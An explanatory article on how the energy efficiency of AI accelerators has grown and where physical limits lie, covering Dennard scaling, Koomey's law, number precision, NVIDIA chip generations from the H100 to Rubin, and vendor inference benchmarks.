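# Growth in AI computation per watt and its physical limits

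## What computation per watt measures, and why a power cap does not cap computation

Computation per watt, which engineers also call the energy efficiency of computing, is the amount of arithmetic a computer does for the electric power it draws. In artificial intelligence, this arithmetic is mostly multiplications and additions. Training a model takes enormous numbers of them, and each use of the model takes more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

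If this supply of power stopped growing, computation could still grow, because each generation of AI chips has done more arithmetic with the same energy, and a data centre can replace old chips with new ones. How much it could grow depends on how fast efficiency improves and how long it can keep improving. Published answers often differ only because researchers measured different quantities.

### The units

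A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a 700-watt chip uses 700 joules every second. Dividing operations per second by joules per second cancels the seconds and leaves operations per joule, so "FLOP/s per watt" and "FLOP per joule" mean the same thing.

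An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. One example is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American chip company NVIDIA announced in 2022. NVIDIA lists its rated power as up to 700 watts and its top speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraFLOP/s (one teraFLOP is 10¹² operations). Rated power, also called thermal design power (TDP), is the power that a chip can draw under sustained load and that its cooling must remove as heat.

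The H100's advertised speed has to be halved because it assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some numbers that are zero. NVIDIA's technical account of the chip (2022) gives sparse rates exactly double the dense rates, which count every operation. The dense rate at 16 bits is 989 teraFLOP/s, the figure Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use for their calculations in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Dividing this by 700 watts gives about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

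This is the H100's peak efficiency, which is the maximum rate on its specification divided by its rated power. Delivered efficiency is much lower. It is the useful work done on a real task divided by all the power used, including power for cooling and networking.

### From a supply of power to a quantity of computation

One identity connects the two:

computation = (facility power ÷ facility overhead) × peak FLOP per joule × utilisation × time

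Facility overhead is the total power of the data centre divided by the power of its accelerators. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. It is below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates the power demand of a cluster by multiplying the rated power per chip by the number of chips and then by the overheads.

A 1-gigawatt site filled with H100s would deliver 400 megawatts to the accelerators, assuming an overhead of 2.5, the multiplier Epoch AI applies for servers, networking and cooling. That is enough for about 570,000 H100s. At 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, their combined peak would be 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the site would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a figure of around 10²⁶ operations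 for training a recent frontier model, so the site's total would equal roughly fifteen such training runs.

The 30% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *From Chips to Grids*, from the European think tank interface, puts typical utilisation in clusters with several clients at 30–40%, although its measure appears to include idle hardware too and so is only loosely comparable. The calculation also assumes that every chip draws its full rated power. This tends to make the result too low, because real draw varies with the workload, and an operator who knew that the chips never all peaked together could fit more of them under the same cap.

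Delivered efficiency in this example is 0.3 ÷ 2.5, or 12%, of peak. Utilisation cannot exceed 100% and overhead cannot fall below 1, so perfecting both would multiply output by about eight, a gain available only once. Running for longer adds computation only in proportion to the time. The identity sets no ceiling on the remaining factor, peak FLOP per joule, whose limit depends on physics and engineering.

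The speed of a single chip does not appear in the identity. If a new accelerator is four times as fast as the old one and draws twice the power, the site can run half as many but do twice the computation. If it is twice as fast and draws twice the power, the site's total computation stays the same.

### The argument and the evidence it needs

Set out as premises, the case for growth under a power cap is short:

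1. The power available for AI is fixed.
2. FLOP per joule keeps rising from one generation of accelerators to the next.
3. Operators can replace old accelerators with new ones.
4. Therefore the computation available for AI rises.

There is also an unstated condition that overhead and utilisation do not worsen enough to cancel the gain. Testing it requires measurements of running systems and whole data centres, because chip specifications describe only what a chip could do under ideal conditions.

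Fixed power is an assumption, not a description of the present. Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of data centres have been roughly doubling every year. Regulation, a shortage of generating plant or slow grid connections might hold power fixed in the future. The evidence relevant to this assumption is about construction and electricity supply, not the physics of chips.

The argument depends most on the premise that efficiency will keep rising, and no single kind of evidence settles whether it will. Hardware specifications show how fast peak efficiency has improved. Circuit-level accounts of energy use and experiments in training models on numbers with fewer bits help show whether the sources of past gains can supply more. Physical models estimate the efficiency limit of conventional chips, and prototypes give an early idea of what other hardware might achieve.

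Replacing chips depends mostly on money and factory output. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs, so an operator with spare power has little reason to retire a working chip just because a newer one is more efficient. Under a binding cap, the operator has more reason to replace it, because every old chip uses power that a better one could use. This makes the premise look plausible, provided someone buys the new chips.

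A power cap would drastically slow growth in computation, but would not stop it. Epoch AI, working with the electricity research institute EPRI, forecast growth in the power demand of frontier training runs by dividing growth in their computation, a factor of 4 to 5 a year, by gains in energy efficiency (26% a year across a broad set of GPUs, 40% for the leading ones) and by the lengthening of training runs. This gave growth in power by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. If power and run length were held flat instead, computation per run could grow only as fast as efficiency and utilisation allowed. On those efficiency figures, it would grow by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

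### Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

For about three decades, efficiency improved almost as a by-product of making transistors smaller. The engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) sets out their reasoning. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of κ, typically 1.4 per generation, and its voltage falls by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area (κ²) and each switches 1.4 times as fast (κ). The energy needed to switch a transistor once is proportional to capacitance (the charge the circuit must move per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of κ and voltage squared by a factor of κ², so the energy falls by a factor of κ³, or about 2.7.

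Under Dennard scaling, each generation of a chip of a given size had κ² times as many transistors, switching κ times as often and using 1/κ³ as much energy per switch, so the chip drew the same power as before. It could therefore do about 2.7 times as much switching per generation with no rise in its heat output.

It depended on lowering the voltage, and in the early 2000s designers reached the point where they could lower it no further. A transistor is a switch that raises or lowers an energy barrier to electrons, and the height of the barrier when the switch is off is its threshold voltage. At any temperature above absolute zero, some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier, so a little current leaks through even when the switch is off. According to the Council's figures, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold. Thresholds started at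 around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible, and halving the threshold multiplies leakage about ten-thousandfold. Temperature sets this relationship, and a finer manufacturing process does not change it.

Designers also could not hold the threshold voltage fixed and keep cutting the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Both voltages therefore stalled. According to the Council, the problem began with the 130-nanometre generation of chips and seriously affected power at the 90-nanometre generation, which manufacturers were producing in volume by the mid-2000s. When voltage stays constant, shrinking a transistor by κ lowers the energy per switch by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7, because only the capacitance falls.

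Computation per watt depends on how designers arrange transistors as well as on the transistors themselves. The Council cites a comparison of two Intel processors, adjusted to the same manufacturing technology, in which the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 but used about 23 times the power, so each instruction took roughly 4 times the energy. Using many simpler units in parallel recovers some of the lost efficiency. The Council also named circuits specialised for particular applications as a promising route, and AI accelerators are circuits of this kind.

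Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the combined effect of better transistors and better designs. It is an empirical trend with no theory behind it comparable to Dennard's. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, FLOP per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards, so annual growth fell from nearly 60% to a little under 30%. Writing in Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD gave almost the same doubling times, 1.6 and 2.6 years. They noted that over a decade, doubling every year and a half yields a 100-fold gain, while doubling every two and a half years yields a 16-fold gain.

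In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to "2000 or so", a few years earlier than the usual account. He adds that AMD's data for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. This matters for power caps because efficiency kept improving for well over a decade after its best-understood cause had ended.

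Koomey's law describes the efficiency of computers running at peak output. Koomey and Naffziger thought this was the wrong measure for most machines, because a typical computer runs at its peak only 1–2% of the time and saving power when idle matters more. They made an exception for specialised scientific servers. A data centre full of expensive accelerators is closer to that exception, so peak efficiency is the more relevant measure for it.

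### Precision

FLOP differ in precision, the fixed number of bits a computer uses to store each number. The computer divides these bits between a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the digits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, 8 bits allow 256 and 4 bits allow 16. The H100 has two layouts for 8-bit numbers, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, and another with 5 and 2, which covers a wider range in coarser steps. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares the 4-bit format to a codebook of 15 marks (zero uses two of the 16 patterns). Numbers this coarse are usable only in groups that share a scale. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, every 16 values share one 8-bit scale, so each value takes up about 4.5 bits.

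Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less movement of data. Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 4-bit integers takes about 300 transistors. With the simplest method the count grows as the square of the number of bits, which gives about 4,800 for 16-bit integers. The same chip at the same power therefore has several efficiencies, as NVIDIA's specification for the H100 shows once its rates are divided by 700 watts:

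| Number format | Peak rate (teraFLOP/s) | Peak efficiency (10¹² FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, dense | 67 | 0.10 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 5.7 |

The highest figure in the table is nearly sixty times the lowest for the same hardware, so it is easy to compare unlike figures. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists the H100 at 5.65 × 10¹² operations per joule beside several chips modelled on the brain. That is the sparse 8-bit figure, four times the chip's figure for dense 16-bit work. The top machine in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), a ranking of supercomputers by efficiency, achieves 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, or 0.073 in the table's units. It uses NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation. Its score is about one-twentieth of the H100's 16-bit figure,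 mainly because the benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, and partly because TOP500 ranks the performance achieved by a whole system rather than a chip's theoretical peak.

Comparisons across chip generations can mislead in the same way. On NVIDIA's newer GB300, the peak 4-bit rate is three times the 8-bit rate, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a report on a family of language models. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit rate with the H100's 16-bit rate therefore combines the effect of shorter numbers with whatever the newer chip gained at equal precision. Shorter numbers may still be a real gain if a model trained with them turns out as good, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports 4-bit training with accuracy comparable to 8-bit. But this gain comes from changing what counts as an operation, and a forecast needs to separate it from improvements in the hardware.

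## What chip specifications show about the rate of improvement

Manufacturers list a separate peak rate for each number format, so anyone can compare a chip's efficiency with its predecessor's at the same precision. Researchers using this method have estimated long-run growth rates of about 26%, 34% and 40% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of roughly 10, 19 and 29 times, so a forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen.

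### Published estimates of the trend

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2023 survey of machine-learning hardware. The survey covered 47 accelerators commonly used in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. For the 43 with enough data, the researchers calculated peak efficiency at 32-bit precision and fitted an exponential trend. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years. Among general GPUs, most of which were not used for AI research, it doubled every 2.7 years.

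The highest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), is that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI accelerators) doubles every two years. At that point, Meta's MTIA was the most efficient chip for 16-bit work, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the H100 ranked second. The MTIA is much slower, with a peak 16-bit rate less than a fifth of the H100's in Epoch AI's hardware database.

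In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 57 whole installations that first ran between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they did. They divided each system's combined peak computing rate by the power requirement of the whole data centre, including networking and cooling. Efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43.

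Much of the spread between these estimates comes from the choice of chips and number format. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip rose 1.6-fold a year in the leading supercomputers, against 1.38-fold for AI chips in general at 16 bits. They attribute the difference to large systems using the best chips available. For AI chips in general, 32-bit speed rose more slowly, at 1.28-fold a year. These rates are for speed, but estimates of efficiency growth would likewise be higher for leading chips at 16 bits than for an average across all chips at 32 bits.

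The estimates also conflict less than they appear to, since the interval around 1.34 contains both of Epoch AI's central figures. The supercomputer study is not a fully independent check on the chip trends, however. Where an operator had not reported its power demand, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips. They assumed that chips always account for the same share of the computing equipment's power, so these estimates could not reflect improvements in the other equipment. For cooling and power conversion, they used industry-wide data that implied gains of less than 5% a year. Their conclusion that better chips produced almost all of the improvement is plausible, but their method made it likely that they would find this.

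If speed per chip rose 1.6-fold a year and energy efficiency rose 1.34-fold, power use per chip must have risen by about 20% a year. Much of the increase in speed therefore came from using more power, and that part adds no total computation when total power is capped.

None of these estimates includes the newest hardware. The H100 made up half of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset only in mid-2024, and NVIDIA has since released two more generations of chips.

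### From the H100 to Rubin

The generation after the H100 is called Blackwell. Its main product for large AI systems is the GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's general-purpose processors. NVIDIA followed it with an upgraded version, the GB300, and then with the Rubin generation, which went into production in 2026.

The table gives dense rates per GPU. The GB200's rates and rated power come from *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a reference page by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The GB300's 4-bit rate comes from NVIDIA's specification for a 72-GPU rack, and Rubin's rates come from NVIDIA's page for the newer rack. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a technical analysis also from SemiAnalysis, is the source for Rubin's power and for the 1,400 watts assumed here for the GB300. It gives a range of 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Blackwell chips.

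| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Peak rate at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Peak efficiency at 16 / 8 / 4 bits (10¹² FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 0.99 / 1.98 / none | 1.4 / 2.8 / none |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2.5 / 5 / 10 | 2.1 / 4.2 / 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 2.5 / 5 / 15 | 1.8 / 3.6 / 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 1.7 / 7.6 / 15.2 |

From the H100 to the GB200, the peak rate rose about 2.5-fold at both 16 and 8 bits while power rose 1.7-fold, so efficiency improved by 47% in both formats. From the GB200 to Rubin, power rose 1.9-fold, the 8-bit and 4-bit rates rose 3.5-fold, and the 16-bit rate rose only 1.6-fold. Efficiency therefore rose by 83% at 8 and 4 bits but fell by 17% at 16 bits. At full power, Rubin does less 16-bit arithmetic per joule than the Meta chip that Epoch AI listed in 2024.

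Chu and colleagues break the 3.5-fold increase into three factors. Rubin has 224 processing blocks to Blackwell's 160, a factor of 1.4. Its clock runs at 2.38 gigahertz instead of 1.90, a factor of 1.25. NVIDIA also doubled the number of 4-bit and 8-bit operations that each block's matrix circuits perform per clock cycle, but not the number of 16-bit operations, which gained only from the extra blocks and faster clock. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a bet that most training and inference will move to 8 and 4 bits.

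NVIDIA has raised 16-bit speed since the H100 by adding transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, Blackwell 208 billion and Rubin 336 billion, and all three chips deliver about 12 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit computation per billion transistors. Their 16-bit efficiency has therefore changed only because the power per transistor changed. Power fell from 8.8 watts per billion transistors in the H100 to 5.8 in the GB200, then rose to 6.8 in Rubin. Some of that rise may come from Rubin's much faster memory, because rated power also covers the memory packaged with the processor. At 8 bits, the rate per transistor stayed flat from the H100 to Blackwell, then more than doubled in Rubin.

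The GB300 is a smaller example of the same choice. NVIDIA raised the dense 4-bit rate by half and left the 8-bit and 16-bit rates unchanged. Power rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, so 4-bit efficiency rose by only 29%, and efficiency in the other two formats fell by 14%.

Longer number formats have done worse than shorter ones, and their efficiency on NVIDIA's flagship chips has fallen since 2022. Epoch AI's 2023 trend tracks the 32-bit rate without the specialised matrix circuits. That rate rose from 67 teraFLOP/s on the H100 to 130 on Rubin, but power more than tripled, so efficiency fell by about 40%. The 64-bit rate that NVIDIA lists halved from 67 to 33 teraFLOP/s, which cut efficiency by about 85% for work that needs 64-bit arithmetic, such as some climate and fluid simulations.

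These chips all come from one manufacturer, NVIDIA, though it is a dominant one. In Pilz and colleagues' data, its V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, and its H100 made up more than half by July 2024.

### The effect of the power setting

Even at a fixed precision, a chip's efficiency depends on how fast its maker runs the same design. The hardware reseller Exxact lists versions of Blackwell with the same transistor count and manufacturing process. At 8 bits, the 700-watt B100 is rated at 3.5 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s), the 1,000-watt B200 at 4.5, and the 1,200-watt GPU in the GB200 at 5. These ratings equal 5.0, 4.5 and 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Each extra watt adds less speed, mainly because a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage.

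The measured rate of progress depends on which version of a chip is compared. From the H100 to the B100, 8-bit efficiency improved by 77% with power constant at 700 watts. From the H100 to the GB200, it improved by 47%. The B100 and GB200 use the same underlying technology, but in the GB200 NVIDIA gave up part of the efficiency gain for more speed per chip. A data centre operator would prefer the B100 if power were scarce and the GB200 if chips were scarce.

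The same problem arises with Rubin. Chu and colleagues describe two default power settings for the same chip. Max-P, at 2,300 watts, is for the greatest speed, and Max-Q, at 1,800 watts, is the setting NVIDIA believes gives the most performance per watt. Customers can set other limits below 2,300 watts, and several large operators have run earlier GPUs at reduced power to get more performance per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial source as saying that NVIDIA raised the rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay clearly ahead of AMD's competing MI455X, which was expected to draw around 1,700 watts.

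NVIDIA has not listed a separate peak rate for 1,800 watts, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If Rubin kept its full rate at the lower setting, its 8-bit efficiency would be 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, but it will probably lose some speed. Chu and colleagues say that choosing Max-P raises a rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by well under 20%, so a rack at Max-Q should keep more than 83% of its performance. If peak arithmetic behaves like overall performance, 8-bit efficiency at 1,800 watts is between 8.1 and 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, roughly double the GB200's. The 16-bit figure is between 1.9 and 2.2 × 10¹², about level with the GB200's 2.1 × 10¹², so the power setting partly explains the apparent fall at 16 bits but not the lack of progress.

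### Annual rates and the contribution of shorter numbers

Converting these gains to annual rates requires a date for each chip. Epoch AI's database dates the H100 to September 2022 and the GB200 to June 2024. Rubin is harder to date because production ramped up over several months and the first published test results, in July 2026, came from engineering samples. This section uses September 2026, a round four years after the H100. The table compares each chip at its highest power setting.

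| Number format | H100 to GB200 | GB200 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | × 1.47 | × 0.83 | × 1.2 | 5% |
| 8-bit | × 1.47 | × 1.83 | × 2.7 | 28% |
| Shortest available (8-bit on the H100, 4-bit afterwards) | × 2.95 | × 1.83 | × 5.4 | 52% |

Moving Rubin's date by half a year either way would put the 8-bit rate between 25% and 33% a year. Running Rubin at 1,800 watts would raise the 8-bit rate to between 30% and 36%, and the 16-bit rate to between 7% and 12%. Neither change brings 16-bit progress near the 34% or 40% a year of the published trends, which both use 16-bit figures. Progress at 8 bits has stayed close to the long-run rate, at 26% a year from the H100 to the GB200 and 31% a year from the GB200 to Rubin.

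Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on Rubin raises peak efficiency 10.8-fold, or about 3.4 doublings. This comparison combines the effects of better hardware and using fewer bits, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The 3.4 doublings from the H100 to Rubin can be divided between hardware and shorter numbers in two defensible ways. If the chips are compared at 16 bits, the hardware contributes a factor of 1.2, and dropping from 16 to 4 bits on Rubin contributes a factor of 8.75, or 3.1 doublings. If they are compared at 8 bits, the hardware contributes a factor of 2.7, and shorter numbers contribute a factor of 4, or 2.0 doublings, one from dropping from 16 to 8 bits on the H100 and the other from dropping from 8 to 4 bits on Rubin.

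The answers differ because halving the bits from 16 to 8 doubles the computation rate on NVIDIA's H100 and GB200 but more than quadruples it on Rubin. Rubin is therefore a large hardware improvement for a developer who was already working in 8 bits, but almost no improvement for one who has to stay at 16. By either calculation, more than half of the gain came from lower precision.

The 28% annual improvement at 8 bits is the better starting point for a forecast, but it is less reliable than a smooth trend would be. More than half of it comes from one design decision, to double the short-format circuits in Rubin. Without that doubling, changes in the number of blocks and the clock speed would have raised 8-bit throughput by a factor of about 1.75, which is less than the increase in power, so efficiency would have fallen slightly.

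An earlier shift, from ordinary circuits at 32 bits to matrix circuits at fewer bits, had an even larger effect. Epoch AI found in its 2023 survey that an accelerator's matrix circuits ran on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as the same chip's ordinary circuits did at 32 bits, and about 13 times as fast at 8 bits. For the H100, the factors were 15 and 30. An eightfold gain at the same rated power equals nine years of progress at the trend of doubling every 3.0 years. Epoch AI cautions that using fewer bits was only part of the cause, since designers had also built circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. That specialisation made the hardware more efficient, but designers can introduce it only once.

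### Sparse rates

Comparing specifications can overstate or understate improvement when one rate assumes sparsity and the other does not. NVIDIA's page for the GB200 rack lists 360 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 720 at 8 bits. Both figures assume sparsity and are twice the dense rates. The page lists both sparse and dense rates only for 4 bits. The Rubin page lists dense rates of 288 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,260 at 8 bits. Dense speed therefore rose by 60% at 16 bits and 250% at 8 bits, but comparing the listed figures directly would show a 20% fall and a 75% rise.

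NVIDIA's 4-bit comparison of Rubin with Blackwell overstates the gain because it uses a sparse rate for Rubin and a dense rate for Blackwell. NVIDIA advertises Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, the running of a finished model, and calls this five times Blackwell's performance, which it takes as 10 petaFLOP/s. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* points out that Blackwell's sparse rate was 20 petaFLOP/s, which makes the gain 2.5-fold. The dense rates, 35 petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell, give a 3.5-fold gain.

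Whether Rubin's figure of 50 should count depends on how the chip reaches it. Earlier chips could skip zeros only among a model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, and only if developers forced two of every four weights to zero. Most developers ignored the feature because it reduced accuracy. Rubin applies the same pattern to activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues understood the chip to remove only values that were already zero, which would not affect accuracy. By July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, instead described the hardware as keeping two values in each group of four and setting the other two to zero. When applied to attention scores, which determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its input, this discards half of them. Ibarra and colleagues doubted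 that accuracy would be unaffected and noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data.

NVIDIA presented benchmark results a month later. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference, the results with sparsity stayed close to the dense results, and NVIDIA said that most models would need no changes. NVIDIA selected the tests, but the results make the feature more credible than its predecessor. Even so, the 50 petaFLOP/s figure counts operations that the chip skips, and NVIDIA quotes 35 petaFLOP/s for training, so 35 is the right figure for comparing computation per watt.

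### Rated power

The chip's power draw is less certain than its computing rate. NVIDIA's Rubin page lists rates, memory and the inlet temperature of the cooling water, but no wattage for the chip. The 2,300-watt figure comes from outside analysts. It is plausible because a separate NVIDIA document gives the thermal design power of a Rubin rack as 227 kilowatts at the highest setting. Seventy-two GPUs at 2,300 watts would use 166 kilowatts, leaving 61 for the rack's 36 general-purpose processors, its network switches and everything else.

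Rack power also allows a rough check on the chip-level comparison. Rack power comes to 3.15 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, compared with the 1.87 kilowatts SemiAnalysis gives for the GB200, including its share of processors, networking and cooling. By these figures, 8-bit efficiency doubled and 16-bit efficiency fell by 5%, the same pattern as in the chip-level comparison. The Rubin figure leaves out the cooling plant, which somewhat favours Rubin.

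NVIDIA has recently preferred to quote specifications for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" containing 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a 4-bit training rate of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That rate is 40,000 times the peak rate of one chip. Dividing it by 100 megawatts gives 14 × 10¹² FLOP per joule for the entire site, only slightly below the 15.2 × 10¹² for the chip alone, which would leave almost no power for cooling, networking and the other processors.

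This is because the site could not run all its GPUs at full power at once. At 227 kilowatts per rack, 40,000 GPUs would need 126 megawatts before any cooling, and still about 105 megawatts at the lower power setting. In its figures, NVIDIA assumes the use of MaxLPS, a power-management system that shifts power between racks as their demand varies and lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs under the same power cap. But NVIDIA warns in its documentation that training leaves less room for this than inference does, and the quoted training rate does not account for that difference.

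NVIDIA states that rated power is "not a prediction of observed workload power". According to Epoch AI's survey, a chip's momentary peak is often 1.5 times its rating, its average draw is usually below the rating, and companies build in different safety margins. Rated power is therefore more reliable for comparing successive chips from one company than for comparing chips from different companies, such as NVIDIA and AMD.

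### Memory

A chip reaches its peak rate only when numbers arrive at its arithmetic circuits as fast as the circuits can use them. In Epoch AI's survey, 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its main memory, doubled only about every 4 years.

NVIDIA has since raised bandwidth faster than that, though not as fast as low-precision arithmetic. The cloud provider DataCrunch lists the H100 at 3.35 terabytes per second and the GB200 at 8, and NVIDIA lists Rubin at 19.2. These chips can move about 4.8, 6.7 and 8.3 billion bytes per joule, respectively. The amount per joule rose 1.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin, compared with 2.7-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

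To reach its 8-bit peak, an H100 must perform about 590 operations for every byte it fetches from memory. The GB200 must perform 625 and Rubin about 910. Training on large batches of data can get near those ratios because it can reuse each number many times. Generating text for a few users at a time cannot, because the chip must reread the model's weights for each new token (a fragment of text) and does little arithmetic with each weight. The efficiency of this work follows bytes per joule more closely than FLOP per joule. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but this is weak evidence about FLOP per joule because token output also depends on memory, networking and software.

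The memory bandwidth announced for a new chip can also change. NVIDIA announced Rubin with 13 terabytes per second, then raised its target to 22. Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that memory suppliers were struggling to meet the higher target and expected early shipments to provide closer to 20.

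## What running systems and whole data centres show

At its specified peak rate, Rubin does about twice as much low-precision arithmetic per joule as the GB200. Companies testing running systems have reported that it produces ten times as many tokens as the GB200 for the same power, and up to thirty times as many as the GB300. Both kinds of figure can be right, because utilisation can differ between two machines by far more than their peak rates do. But the largest ratios apply only to particular models at particular response speeds, and the reported gains in training are much smaller.

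### Why chips generate text so inefficiently

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, it must reread the model's weights and the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier text.

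Decode can waste most of a chip's peak rate when it serves few users at once. If each weight is one byte, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per user for every byte of weights it fetches. A GB200 needs about 625 operations per byte to reach its 8-bit peak, so on this rough estimate it would have to serve about 310 users in the same step. With a single user, it would run at about 0.3% of its peak.

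Many large models need even more users than this because they are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, as having about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. On average, the model therefore uses each weight for only about one token in 33, and the number of users needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy rises to about 10,000.

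Serving more users together raises total output, but each user waits longer for each token. Engineers therefore plot a system's total tokens per second per megawatt against its interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. One token per second per megawatt equals one token per megajoule. The ratio of two systems' output per megawatt can change greatly with interactivity, so it means little without a stated interactivity.

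### CoreWeave's tenfold result

CoreWeave published the tenfold figure in July 2026. It is a vendor's figure, since CoreWeave rents out the AI machines being compared. The company ran the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on a 72-GPU Rubin rack and compared it with a GB200 rack of the same size. Both used 4-bit NVFP4 numbers and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo software.

Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis examined the result but did not repeat the test. They note that the tenfold gain occurs at about 150 tokens per second per user, that every request was a single exchange with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that the Rubin rack was a pre-production sample. They object mainly that CoreWeave's baseline was GB200 results from 2025, when software for that system was still immature.

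They compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own firm's July 2026 measurements of the GB300, after putting both on the same power basis:

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's output per megawatt relative to GB200 with 2025 software | Relative to GB300 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 times at low speeds | About 2 times |
| 150 | About 10 times | Between 2 and 4 times |
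| 200 | About 6 times | About 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 cannot run this fast | 5.4 times |
| 350 | GB200 cannot run this fast | GB300 cannot run this fast |

The ratio of 5.4 is less impressive than it looks because it compares the systems at 300 tokens per second per user, the GB300's top speed, at which the GB300 serves very few users. Rubin's efficiency also falls as the speed rises, from 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user (about 10 joules per token) to 70,703 at 350 (about 14 joules per token).

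The same analysis allows a rough estimate of how much of the tenfold gain came from comparing Rubin with a GB200 running old software. At 150 tokens per second per user, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost per token at nearly one-eighth of that of a GB200 running 2025 software. Against a GB200 running July 2026 software, Rubin's cost advantage was about 1.5-fold up to 100 tokens per second and threefold at 200, so at 150 it was presumably between the two. Because the GB200 hardware costs the same in both comparisons, the newer software must have raised its output at 150 tokens per second by a factor of at least 2.7. That reduces Rubin's tenfold lead per megawatt to between two- and fourfold.

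### NVIDIA's thirtyfold result

In August 2026, NVIDIA reported a larger gain over a newer system, measuring up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. NVIDIA ran the test itself and published the result before SemiAnalysis, which designed the benchmark, had reviewed it. NVIDIA says that software, including Dynamo and TensorRT-LLM, and 4-bit and 8-bit number formats contribute to such results, but it does not specify which software or precision each of the two racks used.

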